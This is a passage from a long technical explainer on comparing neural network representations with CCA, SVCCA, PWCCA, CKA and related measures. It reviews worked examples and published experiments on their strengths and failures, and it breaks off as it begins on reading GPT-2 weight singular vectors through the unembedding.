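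No neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other. The highest correlation between any two is 0.82. The covariance matrices are

```
C_XX = | 5  3 |    C_YY = | 7.5  2.5 |    C_XY = | 5  5 |
       | 3  5 |           | 2.5  7.5 |           | 1  5 |
```

and whitening gives

```
M = |  0.829  0.513 |
    | −0.251  0.698 |
```

Its singular values are 1 and 0.71. The first pair of directions is (1, 0) in network 1 and (1, 1)/√2 in network 2. Averaging network 2's two neurons gives 3, 1, −3, −1, 0, the same responses as neuron 1 in network 1. The second pair is (3, −5)/√34 in network 1 and (1, −1)/√2 in network 2, with a correlation of 0.71.

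Network 1's two canonical directions are the pair from the first section that have uncorrelated scores but are not orthogonal. Neither is a principal direction, so PCA on network 1 alone would not have found the one signal that the two networks share exactly.

Karakasis and Saad show that canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. In the example, these angles are 0 and 45 degrees, so the subspaces share only one line.

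Multiplying the neurons of either layer by any invertible matrix doesn't change the subspace they span, so the canonical correlations don't change either. This partly addresses the previous section's concern about inner products, because the result doesn't depend on the network's choice of coordinates. Raghu and colleagues demonstrated this by permuting, rotating and rescaling three highly active neurons from a trained network. CCA recovered the original signal from the distorted versions.

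### What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose each layer is a noiseless mixture of signals shared by both networks and signals private to that layer. Karakasis and Saad give conditions under which CCA recovers the span of the shared signals, mainly that the shared signals and the two private sets are linearly independent. The signals need not be orthogonal, and the shared ones may be much weaker than the private ones.

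CCA recovers only the span of the shared features, though. If both networks represent ten features perfectly, the first ten canonical correlations are all 1, and this tie leaves the individual directions undetermined, as equal variances do in PCA. As two networks agree more closely, CCA therefore becomes less useful for identifying which directions in the shared subspace are the features.

With too few examples, CCA also reports a perfect correlation between unrelated layers. Each neuron's centred activations over n examples lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so if the two layers together have more than n − 1 neurons, their subspaces must intersect. The false correlation shrinks slowly as n grows. *Introduction*, a tutorial notebook on the method by the same researchers, fills two "layers" of 100 and 50 neurons with random numbers for 2,000 examples and gets an average canonical correlation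 of 0.21. It recommends using five to ten times as many examples as neurons and comparing the results with those from random numbers of the same shape.

### The SVD step

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so CCA treats a direction that barely varies as the equal of one that dominates the layer. Raghu and colleagues added an SVD beforehand to remove the weak directions, on the view that in neural networks they are mostly noise. The full procedure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), is:

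1. Run both networks on the same inputs and centre each activation matrix.
2. Take the SVD of each matrix and keep the leading directions that together reach 99% of the variance.
3. Replace each matrix with its scores on the directions kept.
4. Run CCA on the two tables of scores, which gives pairs of directions and their correlations ρᵢ.
5. For a single similarity figure, take the mean of the ρᵢ.

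The SVD leaves the scores on the kept directions uncorrelated, so whitening them for CCA only requires dividing by their singular values. If U_X and U_Y hold the kept columns of U for the two layers, then M = U_XᵀU_Y. A direction's variance therefore determines whether it is kept but has no effect after that.

The main text of the paper sets the cutoff at 99% of the variance, but the appendix sets it at 99% of the sum of the unsquared singular values. The appendix's cutoff keeps at least as many directions, and often more. In network 1 of the example, the first direction has 80% of the variance but only 67% of the sum of singular values.

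To show why the SVD is needed, Raghu and colleagues imagine three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 match A and the other 150 are useful but different. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 both between A and B and between A and C, even though A captures everything useful in B but only a quarter of C. If the noise in B has low variance, the SVD cuts B down to 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200.

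In this example, however, the difference shows only in the number of surviving directions. The number of pairs averaged equals the dimension of the smaller subspace, which is 50 in both cases, so the mean is 1 for both comparisons, with or without the SVD.

Keeping fewer directions raises the mean canonical correlation when both layers contain noise. The tutorial compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, using 500 neurons from each layer and 10,000 images. The mean over all 500 canonical correlations is 0.41, compared with 0.19 for random numbers. Keeping only 20 directions per network raises the networks' mean to 0.73 and lowers the mean for random numbers to 0.04.

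Those 20 directions account for only 51% of the sum of the singular values, so the measured similarity of two layers depends heavily on how many directions are kept. The tutorial calls the method a heuristic and warns that weak directions may carry signal in some networks, such as those whose neurons saturate. Wang and colleagues' test of the residual stream's small directions suggests that this is also true of large language models.

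### Making it exact for convolutional layers

Most of the networks in the paper are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so its output is a grid of positions with one channel per filter. To compare the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each channel as a neuron and each position in each image as a separate example. Positions in different layers have no natural correspondence, so to compare different layers they treat each channel at each position as its own neuron. A 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels then has 65,536 neurons, and its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries.

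The discrete Fourier transform makes this manageable by rewriting each channel's grid as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite one, the covariance between two positions depends only on the offset between them. Waves of different frequencies are then uncorrelated, which leaves only the covariances between channels at the same frequency. In the example, the covariance matrix reduces to 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64, about 4.2 million entries in total, which CCA can process one block at a time. The transform only changes coordinates, so it doesn't affect the canonical correlations.

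The result is exact if the dataset includes all the shifts and every layer up to the ones compared is a convolution or pooling layer with the same wrap-around at the edges. Ordinary photograph datasets don't include all the shifts. Even without adding them, Raghu and colleagues show that the transformed covariance is still close to diagonal for one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

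### Comparing layers across networks and over training

Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, plots the shared directions for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the images are sorted by class, the most active neurons of the two networks do not resemble each other. The images' scores on the first two pairs of SVCCA directions, however, are nearly identical across the networks and follow the class boundaries. Scores on one pair are negative for class 8, and scores on the other are positive for classes 2 and 7. This is some evidence that the directions represent meaningful features, though a direction that responds to two unrelated classes may well be a blend of features.

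When Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers of two such networks, the first and last layers were similar and the middle ones less so. A convolutional network and a residual network (ResNet), in which each block adds its output to its input, were most alike in their lower layers, and similarity fell with depth.

Raghu and colleagues used the same mean correlation to follow training. They compared every layer at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, though the very top layers didn't fit this pattern. The bottom-up order appeared in a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and in a recurrent language model.

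Some patterns in the plots have simpler causes. Batch normalisation layers look almost identical to the layers before them because they mostly rescale each neuron, and CCA ignores scale. The small remaining difference comes from the SVD step, which depends on scale. In the ResNet, neighbouring layers look alike because each block's input carries over into its output.

A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2017) published with the paper questioned how general the bottom-up order is, since convolutional networks have fewer parameters in their early layers. The reviewer also noticed that the correlations of some layers stayed fairly low until the very end of training, then jumped to 1. They jumped because the method compares the final layer state with itself. The low values before the jump suggest that parts of these layers keep drifting, and Morcos and colleagues later confirmed that many canonical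 correlations keep changing after a network's accuracy has settled.

If lower layers converge early, there is little reason to keep training them. In freeze training, proposed by Raghu and colleagues, layer l of L stops updating after a fraction l/L of the training time. If all layers require the same amount of computation, this saves roughly half of the gradient computation but none of the forward pass. Over ten runs each on a convolutional network and a ResNet, freeze training also gave somewhat higher test accuracy. The code repository, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes these experiments as preliminary and lists other architectures and learning rates as open questions. The schedule uses only the order in which layers converge, so its success is only weak evidence that the measured similarities are accurate.

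### Where in the network a class appears

SVCCA can also compare a layer with a single output, such as a logit, the score a classifier gives to one class. If one logit replaces the second layer, Y has one column, and CCA returns one correlation, between the logit and its best linear prediction from the layer.

Raghu and colleagues used the Fourier method to compute this correlation at depths from 0 to 74 in an ImageNet ResNet for five classes: fire truck, husky, Eskimo dog and two breeds of terrier. The correlation with the fire truck logit rose at a shallower depth than the others. The husky and Eskimo dog curves were nearly the same, as were the curves for the two terriers.

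Raghu's article says the network learns fire trucks faster, but the experiment uses one trained network, so "earlier" refers to depth, not training time. The matching curves are also less informative than they look, because the logits of two similar breeds probably rise and fall together. If they do, any layer that predicts one will predict the other about equally well.

Another version of the paper reports this test on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network and a ResNet that had three times as many layers. The correlation with the classes depended on what fraction of the layers the image had passed through, not on how many.

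### How many directions a layer needs

All of these comparisons summarize the directions as correlations. To test whether a network depends on the directions themselves, Raghu and colleagues ran SVCCA on matching layers of two CIFAR-10 networks and restricted one network's layer to its top k directions. They replaced each neuron's responses with the closest weighted sum of the k directions' scores, then ran the rest of the network on the restricted activations without retraining.

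In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. The results were similar in a pooling layer of 4,096 neurons and a fully connected layer of 256. Keeping the same number of individual neurons instead of directions worked much worse, whether Raghu and colleagues picked the neurons at random or took the most active ones. They plotted both comparisons for the pooling layer, but only the random neurons for the 512-neuron layer and only the most active ones for the 256-neuron layer.

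Raghu and colleagues also tested whether each direction is just one or two neurons. They restricted the layer to its top k directions, then projected it again onto the m neurons that mattered most to those directions. In the 512-neuron layer, 100 neurons were not enough to keep the accuracy of the first 20 directions. They conclude that each direction is spread over at least five neurons on average. This is a fair lower bound, because if directions share neurons, each must involve even more of them.

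The same idea can be used to compress a network. If x is a layer's output, W is the next layer's weights and P is a k × n matrix that projects onto the top k directions, then (WPᵀ)(Px) can replace Wx. Raghu and colleagues estimated that this reduces parameters and computation to about k/n of the original. They compressed the last five layers before the output, one after another, to 0.35 of their size with almost no loss of accuracy.

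The k/n figure includes only the entries of WPᵀ. The matrix W between the network's 512-neuron and 256-neuron layers has 131,072 entries. At k = 179, which is 0.35 of 512, WPᵀ has 45,824 entries and P has 91,648, for a total of 137,472, which is more than W has. The compressed form is smaller only if P can be merged into the step before it.

Raghu and colleagues tried comparing a layer with the same layer in a second network and with the network's own logits. The logits worked better and produced the 0.35 figure, so the best compression result did not use a second network. Because there are only ten logits, CCA can find at most ten directions that correlate with them, and the other directions kept must have been chosen by some other rule.

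### The missing comparison with PCA

Both baselines in the projection test use individual neurons. The test therefore shows that a few well-chosen combinations of neurons can replace many individual neurons, but not that agreement with a second network is a good way to choose those combinations. PCA also finds combinations of neurons, and it needs only one network. The NeurIPS reviewer asked why the paper used CCA on two networks instead of PCA on one, and suggested PCA as a baseline.

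The published figure has no PCA curve. The researchers' code repository includes a PCA script and a tutorial that covers it, but their notebook *Future Work and Open Questions* still lists low-rank compression as a topic to explore, particularly with partial least squares. This method is related to CCA but maximises covariance instead of correlation.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, PCA always reconstructs a network's activations at least as well as SVCCA does with the same number of directions. In the two-network example, the first canonical direction of network 1 reproduces all of neuron 1's variance and 36% of neuron 2's, or 68% of the total, while the first principal direction reproduces 80%. SVCCA reconstructs less of the variance because it looks for signals that the other network also has.

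If 25 principal directions had preserved the accuracy just as well, the result would mean only that the layer's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions. It would be much more interesting if PCA had needed many more directions, because agreement between networks would then be a better guide than variance to which directions a network uses.

Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, later tested PCA alone on VGG networks, a similar family of convolutional classifiers. They projected all hidden layers at the same time, each onto its own leading principal directions, again without retraining. On CIFAR-10, these subspaces preserved accuracy better than random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Random subspaces are a fairer baseline than random neurons because, like principal directions, they mix neurons.

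In the 13-layer VGG, keeping 99.6% of the variance in each layer made no detectable difference to accuracy over 26 trained networks. Keeping 99% lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, so the low-variance directions can't all have been noise, although keeping 99.9% gave slightly higher accuracy than the full network. In the 19-layer VGG, about 1,841 of 5,860 dimensions (31%) were enough. This is close to the 35% that Raghu and colleagues reached, but it covers all the layers of a different network.

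In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet with eight blocks, also on CIFAR-10. They projected each block's activations onto the leading principal directions and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. In the last four blocks, all three classifiers reached the network's accuracy with ten or fewer directions. In the last three blocks, two or three directions were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy.

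Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier's late activations to cluster around one average per class. Ten class averages span at most nine dimensions once the data are centred. In such a layer, any method that finds the differences between classes should need only about nine directions, well below 25.

Neither paper includes SVCCA, and Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers instead of running the rest of the network, so the direct comparison is still missing. Their results suggest that PCA would have come close to SVCCA in the late layers that Raghu and colleagues tested. Early layers look harder for both methods. In the first half of the ResNet, the best of the three classifiers, which was linear, kept improving as Harley and colleagues added weaker directions, up to the full space.

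## Matching layers between separately trained networks: where SVCCA failed

SVCCA's similarity score is an unweighted mean of the correlations between paired directions, so a pair that accounts for half of a layer's activity counts no more than one that barely passes the variance cutoff. This matters when researchers use the score to match layers between two separately trained networks. Later tests showed that SVCCA was bad at this, at least for image networks.

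### Weighting the canonical correlations

Morcos and colleagues made the first fix to SVCCA. To find out which directions keep drifting after a network's accuracy has settled, they ran CCA between an early checkpoint and the midpoint of training, then picked out the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The best 100 stayed strongly correlated with the layer for the rest of training, while the worst 100 quickly lost their correlation. Morcos and colleagues conclude that the drifting directions are probably noise. Performing the task evidently doesn't require these directions to stay fixed, but a given network might still make some use of them.

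Their method, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions and replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the list of scores on the first layer's i-th canonical direction, scaled to unit length, and let xⱼ be column j of X, the responses of neuron j. The weight of direction i is

αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + |hᵢ·x₃| + …

and the similarity of the layers is

(α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

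A direction gets a large weight if its scores resemble the responses of many active neurons. The PWCCA distance is one minus the similarity.

In the two-neuron networks used earlier to illustrate CCA, the correlations were 1 and 0.71. PWCCA gives network 1's two directions weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the similarity is 0.90, compared with a plain mean of 0.85. If the weights come from network 2 instead, they are 0.59 and 0.41 and the similarity is 0.88, so PWCCA is not symmetric.

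Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons. Some dimensions carried a signal shared by both layers, and the rest carried unrelated noise. As noise filled more of the dimensions, the plain mean fell sharply, the weighted mean barely changed, and SVCCA was in between. The test favors the weighting because the noise was designed to be weaker than the signal.

### Memorising networks and wide networks

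They then used PWCCA to test when separately trained networks become similar. Five convolutional networks learned CIFAR-10 with its correct labels, and five learned it with randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Early layers were about equally similar whichever two networks were compared. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on correct labels, even though both had memorised the same wrong answers. The unweighted mean showed the same broad pattern but did not show that the networks trained on correct labels become more similar in the last two layers.

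Width also had a strong effect. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard size, and the wider networks converged to more similar solutions and were more accurate. The correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that this distance could predict test accuracy using only training data.

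That is probably too hopeful. Width raises both accuracy and similarity, so the two would correlate across widths even if neither affected the other. A fairer test fixes the architecture and varies only the random seed. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, checking whether pairs of networks with a larger gap in accuracy also have less similar final hidden layers. For a ResNet on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rank correlation for PWCCA was −0.02, whereas a good measure would score well above zero.

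PWCCA separated 200 networks with the same architecture but various learning rates into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, even though many of the networks had similar accuracy.

### Finding the corresponding layer

If two networks have the same architecture but different random starts, layer 4 of the first should be more similar to layer 4 of the second than to any other layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used this expectation to test similarity measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart, leaving out the logits. They repeated the test on the 12 encoder sublayers of ten translation transformers, taking the activations at four points in each sublayer. The ranges in the last column cover these four points.

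| Measure | Convolutional layers matched | Transformer sublayers matched |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

The last row is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance that a weighted sum of the other layer's neurons can predict.

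With nine candidate layers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. On the convolutional networks, SVCCA and PWCCA did about as well as guessing, and mean CCA did far worse, which suggests a systematic bias, probably from layer size. A wide layer spans a larger subspace, which can contain more of any other layer's scores, so it tends to look similar to every layer. Kornblith and colleagues also tried other SVCCA cutoffs, but none revealed the layer structure.

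On transformers, by contrast, every measure did far better than the 8% expected from guessing, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All the transformer sublayers have the same width, so none has a size advantage. The number of examples probably also helped. If each position in each channel counts as a neuron, the first convolutional layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens on layers that were presumably much narrower.

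Raghu and colleagues had found that the middle layers of two CIFAR-10 networks were less similar than the first and last layers. In the test, CKA matched the middle layers correctly almost every time, so some of that dissimilarity probably came from SVCCA itself. This criticism applies less to the leading SVCCA directions, because the test used only the average over all directions.

### Overlap weighted by variance

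CKA compares examples with examples. For a centred layer X, the entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of the layer's responses to examples i and j, which is large when the two responses are strong and alike. YYᵀ is the same table for the other layer. Both tables are n × n, whatever the widths of the layers, so their entries can be multiplied one by one and added up:

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖YᵀX‖²

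where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Linear CKA divides this by the lengths of the two tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no neuron in X correlates with any neuron in Y. Without the division, accuracy on the convolutional networks fell from 99.3% to 22.2%.

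SVD shows how CKA relates to CCA. Write X = USVᵀ and Y = U′S′V′ᵀ. Then

YᵀX = V′ S′ (U′ᵀU) S Vᵀ

The outer matrices V′ and Vᵀ don't affect the sum of squares, because their columns and rows are perpendicular unit vectors. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of X and Y, what remains is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here uᵢ·u′ⱼ is the correlation between the scores on principal direction i of X and principal direction j of Y. The mean squared canonical correlation uses the same numbers:

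mean ρ² = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / p

where p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. CCA thus counts all the squared correlations equally. SVCCA counts those between directions that make the cutoff and ignores the rest, and CKA weights each one by the product of the two variances.

CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated, but changes when they are stretched unevenly. Kornblith and colleagues regard this sensitivity to scale as an advantage, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, so the scale of a direction affects what a network learns. They also found that scale is consistent between networks. When they coloured images by their scores on the first two principal directions of one network and plotted them on the first two of another, the colours formed an orderly pattern.

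The directions that the two networks shared were mainly the ones with the largest variance, and there were far fewer of them than the layer had dimensions. In the final pooling layer, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. This is further evidence that PCA would come close to SVCCA in such layers.

### Too few examples

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a family of measures fails on very wide layers. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples (p ≥ n) and X has rank n. The columns of X then span n-dimensional space, so weighted sums of the neurons' responses can equal any list of n numbers, including the responses of any neuron in any other network to the same examples.

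Any other layer Y of the same width and rank therefore equals XA for some invertible matrix A. We can construct A by first adding p − n rows to X that span the missing dimensions, which gives an invertible p × p matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.

Invertible maps don't affect CCA, so CCA must give X and Y the same similarity to any third layer, even if X comes from a trained network and Y contains random numbers. With centred data, the same argument applies to layers with n − 1 or more neurons.

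The trouble starts well before that point, because two layers must overlap once their neurons together outnumber n − 1. With 500 examples, two layers of 400 dimensions each share at least

400 + 400 − 499 = 301

dimensions. At least 301 of the 400 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, and their mean is at least 0.75, whatever the layers contain. Reducing each layer to 20 directions first would remove the forced overlap, which is a practical argument for the SVD step in SVCCA.

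CKA has a milder version of the same problem. Its expected value for two unrelated layers of p random neurons with equal variances, measured on n examples, is roughly p/(n + p). For 400 neurons, this is 0.44 with 500 examples and 0.04 with 10,000. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so they behave like narrower layers and the bias is usually smaller. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on subsets of ImageNet and found that linear CKA and most of its variants were stable at 10,000 images.

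### Two signals with their strengths swapped

The choice of weights alone can decide the result. Let a and b be uncorrelated signals, each with variance 1. Layer X has two neurons with responses 10a and b, and layer Y has two with responses a and 10b. Both layers contain the same two signals, but a has variance 100 in X and 1 in Y, and the reverse is true for b.

| Measure | Calculation | Similarity |
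|---|---|---|
| CCA | Both layers span the same subspace, so both correlations are 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Any weighted mean of 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | (100×1 + 1×100) / (100² + 1²) | 0.02 |
| SVCCA, 99% of the variance | 100/101 = 99.01%, so X keeps only a and Y keeps only b | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of the summed singular values | 10/11 = 90.9%, so both layers keep both signals | 1 |

The two SVCCA rows use the two cutoffs in the 2017 paper. Kornblith and colleagues describe only the one based on variance. The result under that cutoff is sensitive to small changes in variance. If the stronger signal had a variance of 98 instead of 100, it would account for 98.99% of the total, so both layers would keep both signals and the similarity would jump from 0 to 1.

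Both 1 and 0.02 are correct, because CCA and CKA measure different things. CCA better shows whether the next layer could extract the same information from X and Y, since larger weights can make up for a weak signal, while CKA better shows whether the two layers arrange the examples in the same way. But two unrelated layers might also give a CKA of about 0.02, so a researcher who saw only this number could easily miss that X and Y carry identical signals.

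None of the scores shows which direction matches which. CCA finds a tie between two perfect correlations, so it cannot single out a or b. The table of correlations between principal directions does show it:

```
UᵀU′ = | 0  1 |
       | 1  0 |
```

The first principal direction of X matches the second of Y, and the second of X matches the first of Y. This table is more useful for recognising individual directions than any average of its entries, as long as the variances within each layer differ enough for PCA to find stable directions.

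### What CKA misses

CKA became the standard measure after 2019, and researchers soon found problems with it. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) said a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes.

PWCCA failed the first test, in which Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, since it distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model.

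CKA failed the second test. Ding and colleagues deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what was left to predict the sentiment of sentences. They counted the damage as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between networks trained from two different random seeds. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

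| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance directions dominate the score. In BERT, about 23 of the 768 directions were enough to keep it high.

Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method, finds the rotation Q that brings layer X closest to layer Y, minimising ‖Y − XQ‖². If XᵀY has the SVD UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. When each layer has a total sum of squares of 1, the remaining squared distance is 2 minus twice the sum of the singular values in Σ. This distance is 1.60 out of a possible 2 for the two layers with swapped signals, so they are also quite different by this measure, though less so than by CKA.

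For matching directions, the rotation Q may be more useful than the distance. It maps a direction v in X to Qᵀv in Y and preserves right angles, which the maps from CCA generally don't. In the example with swapped signals, Q is the identity, so it correctly matches a with a and b with b.

Ding and colleagues then ran larger benchmarks that correlated each measure's distances with differences in performance. CKA did best across layers and PWCCA did best on deleted directions, each only slightly ahead of Procrustes. In a third benchmark, 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed varied widely in performance on an unfamiliar kind of test sentence. PWCCA tracked these differences best, with a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for CKA. Some of the variation between seeds that Morcos and colleagues had treated as noise therefore seems to affect behaviour. On the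 remaining tests with unfamiliar data, no measure's average correlation exceeded 0.25.

CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens to the CKA between a layer and a copy of itself when some of the copy's points move far away in one direction. For a single point x̂ out of n, CKA approaches

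‖x̂‖² / (average ‖x‖²) × √R / (n − 1)

Here R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions carry the variance. For a typical point among 10,000 examples, with R = 100, the limit is 0.001. The two layers agree on the other 9,999 examples, but the outlier creates one direction with enormous variance, and CKA gives that direction nearly all the weight. The next layer may be unaffected if its weights are perpendicular to the shift.

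A single point has to move very far for this to happen, but a larger group can move much less. Davari and colleagues shifted a subset of the activations in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the shifted and original activations quickly fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

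They also trained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA values they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make the first and last layers look alike, or all the layers look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also drew a Christmas tree and a carrot in the table of similarities. PCA on one of the altered networks showed that training had pushed part of a single class far from everything else, which is the kind of shift their theorem describes.

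Ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular CKA result, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on past work with CKA. But they cite an earlier study in which a few dominant examples produced the blocks of similar layers that CKA shows in large networks, so the problem does occur naturally. A scatter plot of the examples along the leading principal directions is a simple way to check for such dominant examples before relying on a CKA score.

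Klabunde and colleagues' *ReSi* benchmark includes six tests on image, language and graph networks, and no measure did well on all of them. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while SVCCA didn't stand out for any of the three. One test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of the same network get further apart. On a ResNet, the rank correlation was 0.20 for SVCCA, 0.11 for PWCCA and 0.87 for CKA. On BERT, it was 0.64 for SVCCA, 1.00 for PWCCA and 0.96 for CKA. As in Kornblith and colleagues' test, PWCCA did badly on an image network and very well on a transformer.

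Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, raises an objection that no choice of weights can fix. Researchers sometimes use similarity between activations to predict whether training on one task will help with another, but activations alone cannot determine whether the two tasks' updates agree. When a network learns from an example, the change to its output layer is the product of the example's activation and the error in the output. Two tasks with identical activations can therefore have perpendicular updates if their errors are in completely different outputs. In experiments on a vision transformer, CKA had a correlation of only 0.43 with the exact agreement between updates.

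Sweeney also built a set of language tasks that share a prompt and differ only in the word the model must answer with. Measures based on activations picked the best task to train on 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that included the errors picked it 66.7% of the time.

### SVCCA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use SVCCA, often to compare things other than the activations of two image networks. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then used SVCCA to compare the paired features' weights, so each row of the table was a feature instead of an input.

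The highest similarity was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Randomly paired features scored between 0.005 and 0.034 on average, so the pairing clearly reflects something about how the features are arranged. Son and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of the two models are the most alike. Again, which layers are most alike depends on the measure. The average correlation between paired activations was highest between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, but layer 39 was among the less similar layers by SVCCA.

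In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compared the final hidden states of independently trained language models and embedding models. To avoid the spuriously high correlations CCA finds when it has too few examples, they reduced each model's states to 64 or 128 principal directions, fitted CCA on 10,000 examples, and measured the correlations on 2,000 new ones. They used shuffled data as a control. The embedding models shared a strongly correlated subspace.

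They then tested whether the similarity was useful by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's and decoding the result with the second model's output layer. With Qwen2.5-7B's last layer feeding Llama-3-8B's output layer, the combination answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, as many as Qwen did alone. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models, it scored 0%.

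Gorbett and Jana infer that the compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, which seems to contradict Son and colleagues. But they apparently fed the mapped activations straight into the second model's output layer, skipping the rest of that model. An output layer is made to work on the final residual stream, so it might fail just as badly on activations from its own model's middle layers. A fairer test would be to insert the mapped activations at the matching depth and run the remaining layers.

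The third use compares two directions within a single layer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied how models that accept images count the objects in them. They trained one classifier, or probe, to predict the true count from a layer's activations and another to predict the count the model would give. Many probes of both kinds succeeded, even though the models often miscounted.

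El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether the two probes relied on the same directions. They took the SVD of each probe's weights, kept the leading directions, and averaged the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. They call this SVCCA, but the calculation uses no examples, so it measures angles in activation space rather than correlations between scores. The subspaces of the nonlinear probes were nearly perpendicular, and those of the linear probes overlapped more.

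Small subspaces of a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, and two nonlinear probes might use different directions even if they learned the same labels. The steering experiment is stronger evidence that the directions matter. El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the activations away from the linear probe's direction for the model's wrong count and towards its direction for the true count. This raised accuracy on all four of their synthetic datasets, while pushing in random directions lowered it. The push requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it shows that these directions influence the model's count, but not that the model would have used them without it.

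## Reading the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights as lists of words

A similarity score can show that two layers share a direction, but not what the direction represents. In a language model, a quick way to interpret a direction is to apply the unembedding, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token and works on any other vector of the same length. Dar, Geva and colleagues used this method in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* to interpret a transformer's weights without running the model.

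Millidge and Black first tried reading single neurons as lists of words, but most of the lists mixed unrelated topics. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), they switched to singular vectors, mainly those of GPT-2 medium. This OpenAI language model has about 300 million parameters and 24 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP.

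### From a weight matrix to a list

Let u be a unit vector in the residual stream and W_U the unembedding, with one row per token. Then

t = W_U u

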